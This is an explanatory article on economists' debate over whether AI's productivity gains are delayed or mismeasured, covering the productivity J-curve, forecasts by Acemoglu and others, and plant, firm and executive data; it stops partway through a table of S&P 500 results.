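# Chad Syverson's AI productivity paradox argument in the generative AI era

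## What Syverson and his co-authors argued before ChatGPT, 2017–2022

Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, studies productivity, which is how much output firms and economies get from their inputs. In 2017 he, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, the latter two then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to explain why productivity growth in rich countries had roughly halved even as artificial intelligence was starting to match people at recognizing images and speech. They argued that both trends were real and compatible, because a technology with very broad uses takes years to put to work. In a second paper they added that official statistics would first understate and then overstate the productivity gains. Economists have both relied on and attacked the argument since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

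The debate uses two measures of productivity. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined, so it leaves out growth that comes only from adding machines or hours. A bakery that buys a second oven for the same bakers may raise its labor productivity, but its TFP rises only if it gets more bread from a given combination of ovens and hours.

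### The puzzle in 2017

Economists had noticed a similar paradox thirty years earlier. In 1987 Robert Solow, who had devised the standard way of calculating TFP growth, complained in the *New York Times Book Review* that a supposed technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere. *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, quotes his best-known line: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

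US labor productivity growth eventually picked up, then slowed again. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) put it at 2.7% a year in 1947–73, 1.6% in 1974–94, 2.8% in 1995–2004 and 1.3% in 2005–15. He estimated that if the 1995–2004 pace had continued, annual US output would have been about $3 trillion higher, or $9,200 per person.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson first circulated in 2017, starts from that second slump. With one more year of data, US productivity growth still averaged 1.3% for 2005–2016, and growth had also slowed in 28 of 29 other countries. Over much of the same period, the best systems' error rate on ImageNet, a test of labeling photographs, fell from more than 30% to less than 5%, about the human rate. Technology executives and investors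 expected abundance from such advances, while pessimists such as the economist Robert Gordon concluded from the productivity record that the computer boom of 1995–2004 had been a one-off. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for the US Congress, cut its ten-year forecast of labor productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 1.5%.

### Four explanations

Syverson and his co-authors considered four ways to reconcile AI with the productivity statistics. The simplest was "false hopes", the possibility that AI might matter less than its enthusiasts believed. Earlier predictions about technology had failed. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. The authors accepted that AI could also disappoint, but thought it was too early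 to write it off.

Another possible explanation was mismeasurement. People spend hours a day on free apps that add little to measured output, so perhaps the gains had already arrived and statisticians were missing them. Syverson had argued against this view before, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues rejected it as the main cause. Statisticians surely missed many benefits of new goods in earlier decades too, so mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if it had grown.

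Gains might also have gone to a few firms while their rivals wasted resources trying to capture or block those gains. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeting online advertisements and automated trading, where one firm's win is largely another's loss. The productivity gap between leading and average firms had widened. But unequal gains don't necessarily involve enough waste to cancel the benefit to the whole economy, and the authors judged the evidence suggestive at best.

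They settled on implementation lags, meaning the time between a technology's arrival and the point at which firms have reorganized enough to gain from it. The lag arises because firms need time to accumulate enough of the new equipment or software for it to register in national totals, and more time to discover and install what has to go with it, such as new skills and new ways of arranging work. The explanation appealed partly on logical grounds. False hopes would mean that the technologists were wrong, and mismeasurement would mean that the statisticians were. A lag lets both be right, since investors act on expected gains while productivity data measure past output. In the working paper's abstract, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) called lags "likely" the biggest contributor and allowed that one could make a case for each of the other explanations.

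The lag explanation depends on AI being a general purpose technology, meaning one used across the economy that keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam, electricity and the computer did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought machine learning qualified. It applies to any task that involves prediction, from diagnosing a disease to steering a car. It improves as data and computing power grow, and better machine vision was already opening the way to new products such as self-driving cars. They argued that a technology with broader uses requires more reorganization and so takes longer to raise productivity.

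They also argued against the pessimists' practice of projecting recent productivity growth forward. Using US data since 1948, they regressed average labor productivity growth over ten years on growth over the previous ten. An extra percentage point of growth in one decade was associated with less than a tenth of a point more in the next, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero, and growth in the earlier decade explained under 1% of the variation. A decade of slow growth is therefore a poor reason to expect either another one or a boom, so the case for optimism needed other support.

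### Electricity and computers

Syverson and his co-authors drew much of their argument from history. Following the economic historian Paul David, they noted that at least half of US factories had no electric power until 1919, about thirty years after the shift to the type of alternating current that could supply them. Early adopters mainly wanted cheaper power for their existing machinery. The larger gains came when managers replaced the factory's single central power source with a separate motor for each machine. They could then put machines wherever the flow of work required, which made efficient assembly lines possible. The idea looks obvious now, but it took up to thirty years to spread, partly because managers who were very good at running the old kind of factory had trouble imagining another.

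Computers followed a similar course. They reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5%, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. The share had been half that ten years earlier, so computers were only just becoming common when Solow made his remark. Firms also needed time and further spending to benefit from them. Brynjolfsson and the economist Lorin Hitt had found that the benefit to firms from investing in information technology was small after one year and peaked after about seven. Firms that installed large planning systems almost always spent several times as much on training and redesigning their processes as on the hardware and software.

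Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the productivity record of the computer era with that of electric motors and combustion engines. In the earlier era, US labor productivity grew slowly for about 25 years, sped up in 1915–24, slowed until 1932, and then grew 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. By 2017, the computer era had also gone through a slow quarter-century, a fast decade and a second slump. Another acceleration would complete the parallel, though they stressed that nothing guaranteed one. Because electricity and computers both paid off, they show how long a success can take, but they are little help in judging during a slump whether the current technology is a slow success or a failure.

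In her *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox"* (2019), Rebecca Henderson argued that Syverson and his co-authors were, if anything, too optimistic about how quickly AI would be adopted. Henderson, a Harvard economist known for work on why established firms struggle to change, agreed that firms' need to reorganize would hold AI back, but added that society would have to adjust too. The strategy chief of a large accounting firm had told her that the firm planned to hire 75% fewer graduates within four to five years, because AI could take over much of its auditing. She warned that if millions of drivers and junior accountants lost their prospects before governments acted on retraining or relocation, a public backlash could slow adoption further.

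### What single applications could add

Besides citing history, Syverson and his co-authors estimated what a few existing uses of AI might do for national productivity. In 2016 about 3.5 million Americans drove for a living in private industry. If autonomous vehicles cut the number needed for the same work to 1.5 million, 120 million private-sector workers could produce what 122 million had produced before. Labor productivity would rise by 1.7%, or 0.17 percentage points a year over ten years. Call centers employed about 2.2 million people, and if AI replaced 60% of them, productivity would rise by about 1%, again perhaps over a decade.

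Their example of a gain in TFP was a system from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind that cut the energy used to cool a data center by 40%. Cooling all US data centers cost about $2 billion a year at the time, so the same saving everywhere would have been worth about $800 million a year, too little to notice in the national economy.

The driving and call-center scenarios together would add a little under 0.3 points a year to growth, which had fallen by 1.5 points. That estimate also assumes that firms adopt the technology quickly, though the authors cited a projection by the economist Frank Levy that the number of long-distance truck drivers would still grow by about 2% between 2014 and 2024. The calculation therefore supports a noticeable improvement but nothing larger. The case for a return to anything like the 1995–2004 pace depends on the inventions and reorganizations that AI would prompt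 in other industries, which nobody could quantify in advance.

### The productivity J-curve

An implementation lag is a real delay, but it also comes with a measurement error, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) addressed in a follow-up paper, *The Productivity J-Curve*. While firms reorganize, they build intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as redesigned processes, training and new ways of organizing work. Official statisticians do not count most of it as investment. In a 2026 essay, *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson compares two teams of employees. If one team puts up an office building, statisticians record the building as output, but if the other redesigns the company to use AI, they record the team's wages as a cost and no output.

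Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. One year it moves five of them to redesigning how the work gets done, and measured output drops to 95. The next year all 100 return to production and the redesign contributes one extra unit, so measured output is 101. Measured productivity falls 5% and then rises 6.3%, but true TFP doesn't change. In the redesign year the firm made 95 units plus a redesign worth five. The next year it made 101 units using 100 workers plus the redesign as an input, whose services were worth one unit.

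The general rule has the same two parts. Its simplest form already appears in the 2017 paper:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (r₂K₂/Y) × g(K₂) − (zI₂/Y) × g(I₂)

Here Y is measured output, K₂ is the stock of uncounted intangible capital, r₂ is the return on each unit of it, I₂ is new investment in it, z is the price of that investment, and g is a growth rate. The first term on the right is the extra output that the uncounted capital helps to produce, which statisticians wrongly credit to TFP. The second is the growth in uncounted investment, which they leave out of output. When firms first take up a general purpose technology, they have little of this capital and are adding to it fast, so the second term is larger and measured growth is too low. Later the investment levels off, the accumulated capital yields output, and measured growth is too high. Over time the error dips and then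 climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. The economist Larry Summers suggested the name "J-curve", by analogy with the path of a country's trade balance after its currency falls.

By the formula, 5.3 points of the firm's 6.3% rebound come from the five workers going back to work that statisticians count, and only about one point comes from the redesign. A surge in measured productivity after heavy reorganization can therefore come mostly from the reorganization ending.

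### Inferring hidden capital from share prices

To apply the formula to real data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to estimate capital that nobody records. They used stock market values, reasoning that if investors value a company at more than the assets on its books, the excess should reflect what is missing from the books. They compared the market values of US public companies from 1962 to 2017, some 268,000 company-years, with their recorded assets. A dollar of ordinary assets was associated with almost exactly a dollar of market value, and a dollar of accumulated research and development with about two. They interpreted the extra dollar as intangible capital that accompanies each dollar of research.

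They had no company-level data for computer hardware and software, so they assumed a ratio of $10 of market value per dollar invested, based on earlier work, co-written by Brynjolfsson, that found about $12 with a standard error of $4. They also showed results for ratios of five, three and two. The method assumes that share prices are right on average and that markets are competitive. A company that investors value for its market power would appear to have a lot of intangible capital.

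Research and development made little difference because firms had invested in it at a steady rate for decades, so the two errors nearly canceled. Software made more difference because spending on it was still growing much faster than other investment. In the published version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) reported that counting the intangibles tied to hardware and software put TFP 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. Most of that came from software. The estimate assumes a ratio of ten and is considerably smaller at the lower ratios.

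A reader might expect so large a correction to dissolve the slowdown that had started the whole inquiry. It made the slowdown worse:

| Average annual TFP growth | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official measure | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| Adjusted for intangibles | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 points |

The adjustment raised growth in both periods, but more in the earlier one, because the rush into software had depressed measured growth most in the late 1990s. Syverson and his co-authors therefore said that uncounted intangibles did not explain why growth fell after 2004, at least if the ratio stayed constant over time, as they assumed. The J-curve still implies that the official *level* of productivity was well below the true level.

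### The estimate for AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then asked, more speculatively, whether hidden investment in AI might already be holding down measured growth. US GDP grew 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 and 2.17% in 2010–2017. With GDP at $19.5 trillion, closing that gap of 0.55 percentage points would take $107 billion of uncounted output. An outside estimate put corporate investment in AI in 2016 at $26 billion to $39 billion, so they calculated that each measured dollar would have to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of intangible investment to close the gap.

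They called this "not implausible" given a ratio of about ten for computers, but only for 2017. AI investment had been several times smaller a few years before, so it could not explain the weak growth of the early 2010s. Even for 2017, the calculation is generous to the hypothesis. Under their own formula, only a rise in hidden investment lowers measured growth. If the firm in the example kept five workers on redesign for a second year, its output would stay low but would not fall again. Hidden investment could therefore have taken 0.55 percentage points off growth in 2017 only if the full $107 billion was new that year. The shortfall is also in GDP growth, which depends on hours worked as well as productivity.

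### What would count against the argument

An argument that predicts disappointing productivity numbers now and better ones later is hard to disprove, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did say what would count against theirs. If false hopes were the right explanation, they wrote, productivity growth would never escape its slump and the optimists would have to revise their beliefs. They set no deadline, and a defender who expected AI to follow electricity's timetable could ask for a quarter of a century before accepting that the argument had failed.

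In the J-curve paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed an early test of whether a new technology is a general purpose technology. If investment in it fails to generate economically significant intangibles, it does not qualify at that time. The test's weakness is that intangibles inferred from share prices will look large whenever investors are enthusiastic, whether or not firms have reorganized anything. Almost any technology could therefore pass during a stock-market boom.

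On November 11, 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Syverson was still making the joint case at a workshop on the prospects for a productivity boom after the pandemic. In his slides, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022), he again presented implementation lags as the likely answer to the paradox and again said that the J-curve did not explain the post-2004 slowdown. He noted that mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if it had changed in a particular direction around 2004. His view of AI had shifted slightly. Investment before 2020 had probably been too small to affect national figures, but he now thought AI-related intangibles "might just now" be large enough to matter. He calculated that if each dollar of the $1.9 billion expected to go into AI in Australia that year brought five dollars of intangible investment with it, the country's true GDP would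 be 0.4% higher than the official figure.

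## How the delay argument was used and challenged after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT's release, economists began measuring how generative AI affected workers' productivity, and they often found large gains on single tasks. The economist Alex Imas summarizes about twenty such studies in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review that he last updated in March 2026. Customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14–15% more issues an hour. In three trials with nearly 5,000 programmers, those with an AI coding tool completed about 26% more code changes. Yet when Imas first published the review, he saw no clear sign of such gains in national productivity figures.

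Imas gave several reasons for the gap. Many workers had not been properly trained to use AI, and most jobs include tasks that it does not speed up. A programmer who spends half the week writing code and learns to do it twice as fast saves only a quarter of the week, and may lose some of that waiting for colleagues to review the extra code. He added that the economy might be on the downward part of a productivity J-curve. He cited the 15.9% correction that Syverson and his co-authors had calculated for computer hardware and software, which shows how large such an error can get but is not an estimate for AI. He expected the gains to appear in national data soon, and by March 2026 he thought revised US figures had begun to show them.

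Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, was more doubtful. In February 2026 he adapted Solow's line to say that AI was everywhere except in the incoming economic data. He allowed that AI might have a J-curve effect, then added "Maybe not," according to Jason Ma's (2026) *Fortune* article *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. As of May 2026, the index EconPapers listed 192 citations of the 2021 J-curve paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.

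### What people came to mean by a J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had used "J-curve" to mean only the measurement error, but as the term spread, others used it more loosely. Slok used it to describe an implementation lag, in which AI takes time to show up in macroeconomic data. Ma mixed the lag with the measurement error, describing heavy investment that obscures early gains, followed by a takeoff in productivity.

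Other writers apply the label to an adjustment loss, a real fall in a firm's performance while it adapts to a technology. Unlike a measurement error, this loss would still appear in better statistics.

In their original model, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted the output a firm gives up while installing new capital as part of its hidden investment, assuming that the resulting assets are worth what they cost. A failed reorganization can cost just as much and reduce measured productivity by the same amount without creating any asset. In their 2017 argument, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged evidence that failure is the most common outcome of a transformation on this scale. A weak year in a firm's accounts is therefore not enough to tell whether the firm is building assets or wasting money.

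A study of US banks shows how the looser meaning can mislead. In *The Innovation Tax*, Tatsuru Kikuchi (2026) dated each bank's adoption of generative AI to when its regulatory filings first mentioned the technology or related terms. The main estimate compares ten adopters with 36 banks that never mentioned it. Adoption appeared to lower return on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' capital, by 4.28 percentage points. Kikuchi attributed the fall to the investment phase of a J-curve. The analogy would be fair if the banks were paying for training and redesign that will last, but return on equity measures profitability rather than productivity. Bank profits also move with interest rates and bad loans, and ten adopters is a very small sample.

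The quarter-by-quarter results fit the J-curve label even less well. Adopters' returns were already falling behind before they first mentioned AI, then jumped in the quarter when they did. The estimated effect on return on assets rose from about −0.1 to +0.3 percentage points, even though the paper's main finding is that adoption lowers returns. Kikuchi also calls the earlier decline a J-curve, suggesting that banks were spending on preparations, but offers no data on that spending. Kikuchi writes that effects before adoption should be indistinguishable from zero under this method, so the steady decline suggests that the adopters differed from the comparison banks to begin with.

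### A small gain, however long the wait

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, because it would cut costs in only a small part of the economy. Someone could accept everything Syverson and his co-authors said about electricity and still agree with Acemoglu, since a lag postpones a gain without making it larger.

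Acemoglu relied on a version of Hulten's theorem. When AI makes existing tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of the economy that those tasks make up, multiplied by the average cost saving. If tasks worth a tenth of GDP become 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 2%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large as Acemoglu's. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs:

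| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms would profit from automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of value added, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy that AI changes, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. Labor is only part of the cost, so multiplying the next two rows gives the total saving, which is 14.4% and 22.8% respectively. The estimates therefore differ mostly in how much of the economy AI will reach, and less in how much it saves where firms use it. In 2026 Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues applied a similar formula to three scenarios and got TFP gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over the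 six years to 2030.

In his August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organization, Syverson wrote that past general purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade or two. Acemoglu's forecast is 0.07 points a year, and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.68. Both would fall short of that range, although labor productivity can rise by more than TFP if firms also add equipment.

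This arithmetic does not show when the gains will arrive. The formula gives a total, and the annual rates come from spreading it evenly over the period. The ten-year limit affects the total only by limiting how many tasks firms will have automated by then, so a long lag could lower the first decade's total and leave more for the next. A forecast of timing needs a separate assumption about adoption. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) starts from Acemoglu's two factors, and Imas gives its estimate for 2025 as about 0.01 percentage points of TFP growth.

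If AI's total effect is small, however, weak productivity growth can be explained without a lag. A gain of only 0.07 percentage points a year would go unnoticed in national data even if every firm adopted AI promptly. Acemoglu's forecast therefore puts a number on the "false hopes" explanation that Syverson and his co-authors set aside in 2017.

Their best reply is that the formula counts savings on existing tasks but leaves out the inventions that follow, which are what make a technology general purpose. *contra acemoglu on ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point and argues that wider use of AI in research could by itself double productivity growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had also hoped for knock-on effects. For example, self-driving cars might shift retailing toward home delivery and free valuable land now used for parking.

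But Syverson and his coauthors did estimate gains for drivers and call centers in 2017, using much the same arithmetic as Acemoglu. They calculated that those two applications alone would raise labor productivity by about 2.7%, roughly four times the TFP gain Acemoglu expects from all of AI. The two sides therefore disagree about the size of the direct savings as well as what might follow from them.

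### Frey's case against the computer precedent

A powerful technology might also not follow the path of electricity or computers. In May, Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) argued in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Spreadsheets and search engines made it faster to calculate and to find information. A spreadsheet could carry forward a bad number, but its arithmetic was reliable. Generative AI produces the work itself, such as a legal brief or a piece of code, and that work can look right when it is wrong. Someone who knows the subject then has to check it, and Frey calls this extra work the "verification tax".

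The net gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it. Frey uses this to explain why results vary so much between jobs. Support agents gained because their work was standardized and good answers were easy to recognize. In a trial by the research group METR, by contrast, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI tools, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting and correcting. The trial suggests that checking can cancel out the gain, but it is weaker evidence that this still happens, because it had only 16 participants and used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. Frey expects mistakes to become more serious as AI systems act on their own, since an agent can move money or delete a database.

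Checking AI's work takes time on every new task, unlike the one-time investments behind the J-curve, such as redesigning a factory, which leave something useful behind. If AI cuts drafting from 60 minutes to ten but adds 40 minutes of checking, it saves ten minutes, and that saving won't grow unless checking or drafting gets faster. Checking therefore shrinks the eventual gain instead of delaying it. Frey also warns that firms that hire and train fewer junior lawyers and analysts will run short of people who can do the checking.

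Frey's remedy, though, partly supports the argument for delay. He wants audit trails, records of where claims come from and clear standards of care, and he says that courts, insurers and regulators will not produce these as quickly as companies release models. Syverson and his co-authors had this kind of complementary investment in mind. Frey may also make the computer era sound easier than it was, given that firms' gains from information technology peaked only after about seven years. Online shopping took longer still. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that it made up 0.2% of US retail sales in 1999 and was only starting to approach 10% almost two decades later, after companies had built distribution networks and customers had changed their habits. But these precedents offer little guidance on how easy it will become to check AI's work, and the size of the gain could depend on that.

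### Can weak data count against it?

The lag argument was already hard to disprove, and the J-curve makes it harder because weak growth can count as the dip and strong growth as the recovery. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote that the US was moving into a "harvest phase". In August, Syverson wrote in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group that it was too early to place AI on the curve with much precision. He added that even if measured growth stayed slow while AI was in broad use, that would not show that AI was having no effect. Judging by earlier technologies, he thought measurements could understate productivity growth for well over a decade.

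Syverson's remark is correct in the narrow sense that slow growth cannot prove AI has no effect, because uncounted investment could be hiding one. But slow growth can still be evidence against a large effect. In the same essay, Syverson wrote that the longer the recent acceleration in US productivity continues, the more plausible it is that AI is an important driver. If continued fast growth makes a large effect more likely, then a slowdown must make one less likely.

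How much slow growth should lower confidence in a large effect depends on how long a lag one expected. Suppose an economist starts out thinking that a large but delayed effect and a small effect are equally likely. She puts the probability that growth will still be slow after five years at 80% if the effect is large and delayed, and 95% if it is small. Five slow years should then lower her confidence in the large effect only from 50% to 46%. If the probabilities after twenty years are 20% and 95%, twenty slow years should lower it from 50% to 17%. Slow growth is therefore weak evidence against a large effect at first, but becomes stronger evidence the longer it lasts. A defender of the delay argument can avoid this conclusion only by extending the expected lag each time growth stays slow longer than expected, and then the argument no longer predicts anything.

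The conditions for failure in the original papers do little to prevent that, since one has no deadline and the other depends on share prices. The J-curve model is more useful here, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also expressed the error in terms of investment that statisticians do measure. For a single technology, it becomes:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (m − 1) × s × (g(I) − g(K))

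Here m is the market value that goes with each dollar of measured investment in the technology, s is that investment's share of output, g(I) is the growth rate of that investment, and g(K) is the growth rate of the capital stock. Suppose investment in AI is 1% of output and grows 20 percentage points faster than the capital stock. Measured growth is then 1.8 percentage points too low if m is 10, but only 0.2 points too low if m is 2.

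The J-curve can therefore explain weak productivity growth only while investment in AI is growing faster than the capital stock, because after that the statistics no longer understate growth. A strong year is not necessarily the J-curve's later upswing either, since the statistics overstate growth only when investment is growing more slowly than capital. A defender could still justify a deeper dip by assuming a larger m, so these limits depend on how well m is estimated.

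An implementation lag could outlast the measurement error, so economists cannot use the formula to rule it out. They can, however, test the lag explanation without waiting decades for national data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected the firms that benefit most to be those with low adjustment costs and as many of the right complementary changes in place as possible. If firms that redesign their work around AI do no better over time than firms that only buy the tools, a lack of reorganization is not holding back the gains.

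## What plant, firm and executive data show about AI and productivity

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the argument directly. It uses Census Bureau data to measure how American manufacturers' productivity changed when they adopted AI. Its main source is a mandatory survey of about 28,500 plants in 2021, in which managers reported whether they used AI for tasks such as quality control and equipment maintenance. Only about 23% of plants used any. A second source follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2021. These firms reported their AI use in 2017.

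### An early loss in the factories

The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity than otherwise similar plants. This is an association, and it depends on which differences between plants the researchers adjusted for. Before any adjustment, heavier users of AI produced more. That advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for size and industry, and a statistically significant loss appeared only when they also adjusted for each plant's capital.

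To get closer to a causal estimate, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that pushes some plants toward AI but has no other connection to their productivity. The instrument was whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using it. If such expertise affects output only by changing how much AI a plant uses, any productivity gap between plants with and without the barrier must come from AI. Plants without the barrier scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI-use index, and their labor productivity was about 6% lower. The researchers then scaled the productivity gap up to a full standard deviation of AI use, about twelve times the difference between the two groups. For TFP, this gave an estimated loss of about 44%.

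The estimated 44% loss applies to marginal adopters, not to the average factory. Marginal adopters are plants that used AI heavily only because they had the expertise. They make up about 3% of the sample and were much less likely than other plants to be highly digitized, so their AI systems probably had poorer data to learn from. Plants that would have adopted AI anyway because they expected enough profit from it do not influence the estimate. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 65%. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* gives a loss of around 60 percentage points, from an earlier draft.

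The scaling also magnifies errors. Only 12% of managers named a lack of expertise as a barrier, and they may be the ones who had looked into AI seriously and already ran better plants. If their plants were just 1% more productive for that reason, the method would turn that difference into an apparent loss of about 11% from AI. McElheran and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that among custom workshops and single-plant firms, where expertise made no clear difference to AI use, it also made no clear difference to productivity.

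The third method compares each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as good management. Between 2012 and 2017, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% lower productivity. The three methods have different weaknesses but all find an early loss, so the evidence that a loss occurred is stronger than the evidence for its size.

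The evidence for a later recovery is weaker. From 2017 to 2021, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% faster growth in labor productivity over the whole period at the youngest firms, but only 0.3% at the average firm. The average gain is small compared with the earlier 2% loss, although the two figures use slightly different measures of productivity. The follow-up leaves out firms that closed, and the researchers warn that their growth estimates are probably too favorable. Younger firms may not have had a dip to recover from, because the 2012–17 estimates imply that firms less than about 13 years old gained from AI while older ones lost.

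### Real loss or uncounted investment?

McElheran and colleagues attribute the factories' losses mainly to "costly adjustment (not just mismeasurement)" rather than to the uncounted investment in the 2021 J-curve model. Their instrumental-variable estimates suggest that AI led plants to hold more half-finished goods, use more industrial robots and employ fewer people. At plants more than 25 years old, it also led managers to drop practices that had been working, such as having frontline workers review performance figures and making sure they knew the production targets.

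The researchers calculated that losing these practices cost older plants about 32% of their TFP, roughly half of a total loss of 68%. But percentage losses this large cannot simply be added together, and on the logarithmic scale that the regressions use, the share is closer to a third. The researchers also relied on an experiment in Indian factories to estimate the value of good management.

The lost practices are the best evidence that the damage was real, because a plant that gives up a useful routine is destroying intangible capital. The other signs are ambiguous. Half-finished goods tie up money, but they might pile up while a plant works out a better process, and the researchers describe the early losses as investments that bring later gains. To separate waste from investment, they would need to follow the same plants long enough to see whether the disruption led to those gains. But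 they do not know when each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022.

Because adopting AI appears to disrupt factories, these results support the original argument's claim that firms need time to reorganize before they gain. But much of the loss appears to be real, so the study gives little support to the idea that official figures are hiding gains. The data also come from before generative AI, when factories mostly used AI to recognize images or predict demand and breakdowns. Installing such a system may disrupt a business far more than buying chatbot subscriptions. Brynjolfsson co-wrote both the original argument and this study, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

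### How deeply firms use generative AI

By early 2026, most American firms had not integrated generative AI deeply enough to expect large losses or gains. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure was 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. Workers often used it for no more than three tasks. Of the firms using AI, two-thirds used it to help with existing tasks, and only 2% had cut jobs because of it.

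The Census Bureau survey behind these figures previously covered only AI used to produce goods or services, so its older, lower adoption rates are not comparable, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). Grundy and Breaux (2026), in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, explain that the survey now covers 15 business functions, as well as training, changes in workflow and investment in new technology. Syverson and his co-authors based their argument on these last three, which they treat as complementary changes.

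Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly performed better. The delay argument would predict this association, but it may also arise because well-run firms find it easier to spread AI through the business. Shallow use could be the early part of an implementation lag, or it could mean, as Acemoglu assumes in his forecast, that only a few tasks are worth handing to AI.

Firms' use of AI is deepening quickly, at least by volume. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that the amount of text produced by the company's workplace version of ChatGPT grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold at organizations that already had the product at the start. That growth makes it less likely that firms had settled into light use, but it does not show whether the extra text had any value.

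### What executives report

Surveys of executives find higher AI adoption but little effect so far. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% of the firms in their sample used AI. This differs from the Census figure partly because the two surveys reach different firms. The researchers note that published adoption rates vary more than tenfold.

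About nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three. American executives expected 2.25%, or 0.75% a year, which is below the 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year that Syverson attributes to past general purpose technologies. A defender of the delay argument could reply that three years is too short a horizon.

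Taken at face value, the executives' answers about the past show no effect from AI. The reason is unclear, because executives would give the same answers if the gains were still to come, if the gains did not appear in sales, or if there were no gains. Their expectations of future gains are not evidence of a delay either, because executives can be too hopeful about a technology they have just paid for.

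Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, came closer to testing these explanations by measuring productivity in two ways. They asked nearly 750 finance executives, mostly in late 2025, how much AI had raised output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracted the percentage change in employment from the percentage change in revenue to get an implied productivity gain. For 2025, executives reported an average gain of 1.8%, but their answers about revenue and employment implied only 0.6%. The median was zero on both measures, so a minority of firms accounted for the gains.

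Baslandze and colleagues think the gap reflects delayed revenue and improvements in quality that revenue does not capture, which would be a form of mismeasurement. As evidence of a delay, they point out that executives' forecasts for 2026 also implied a gain of 1.8%, which would be consistent with revenue catching up a year late. But this compares a perception with a forecast, and executives who overestimate what AI has already done may also overestimate what it will do next. Competition could also keep revenue flat if firms pass their savings on to customers as lower prices. The productivity gain would then be real, and national statisticians could still detect it because they adjust output for price changes. Asking the same firms how their revenue actually changed in 2026 would help distinguish a delay from optimism.

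### Large companies' accounts

Company accounts don't rely on managers to judge their own projects. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score the use of AI at 510 large American companies, based on their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. Scores ranged from 1 (no use) to 5 (deep integration). By 2025, 11% of the companies had reached the top score. The researchers compared each company's results at different scores, after removing changes that affected all companies in a given year. The table shows the differences from a score of 1, with those statistically significant at the 5% level in bold.

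| Stage of adoption | Net profit margin | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
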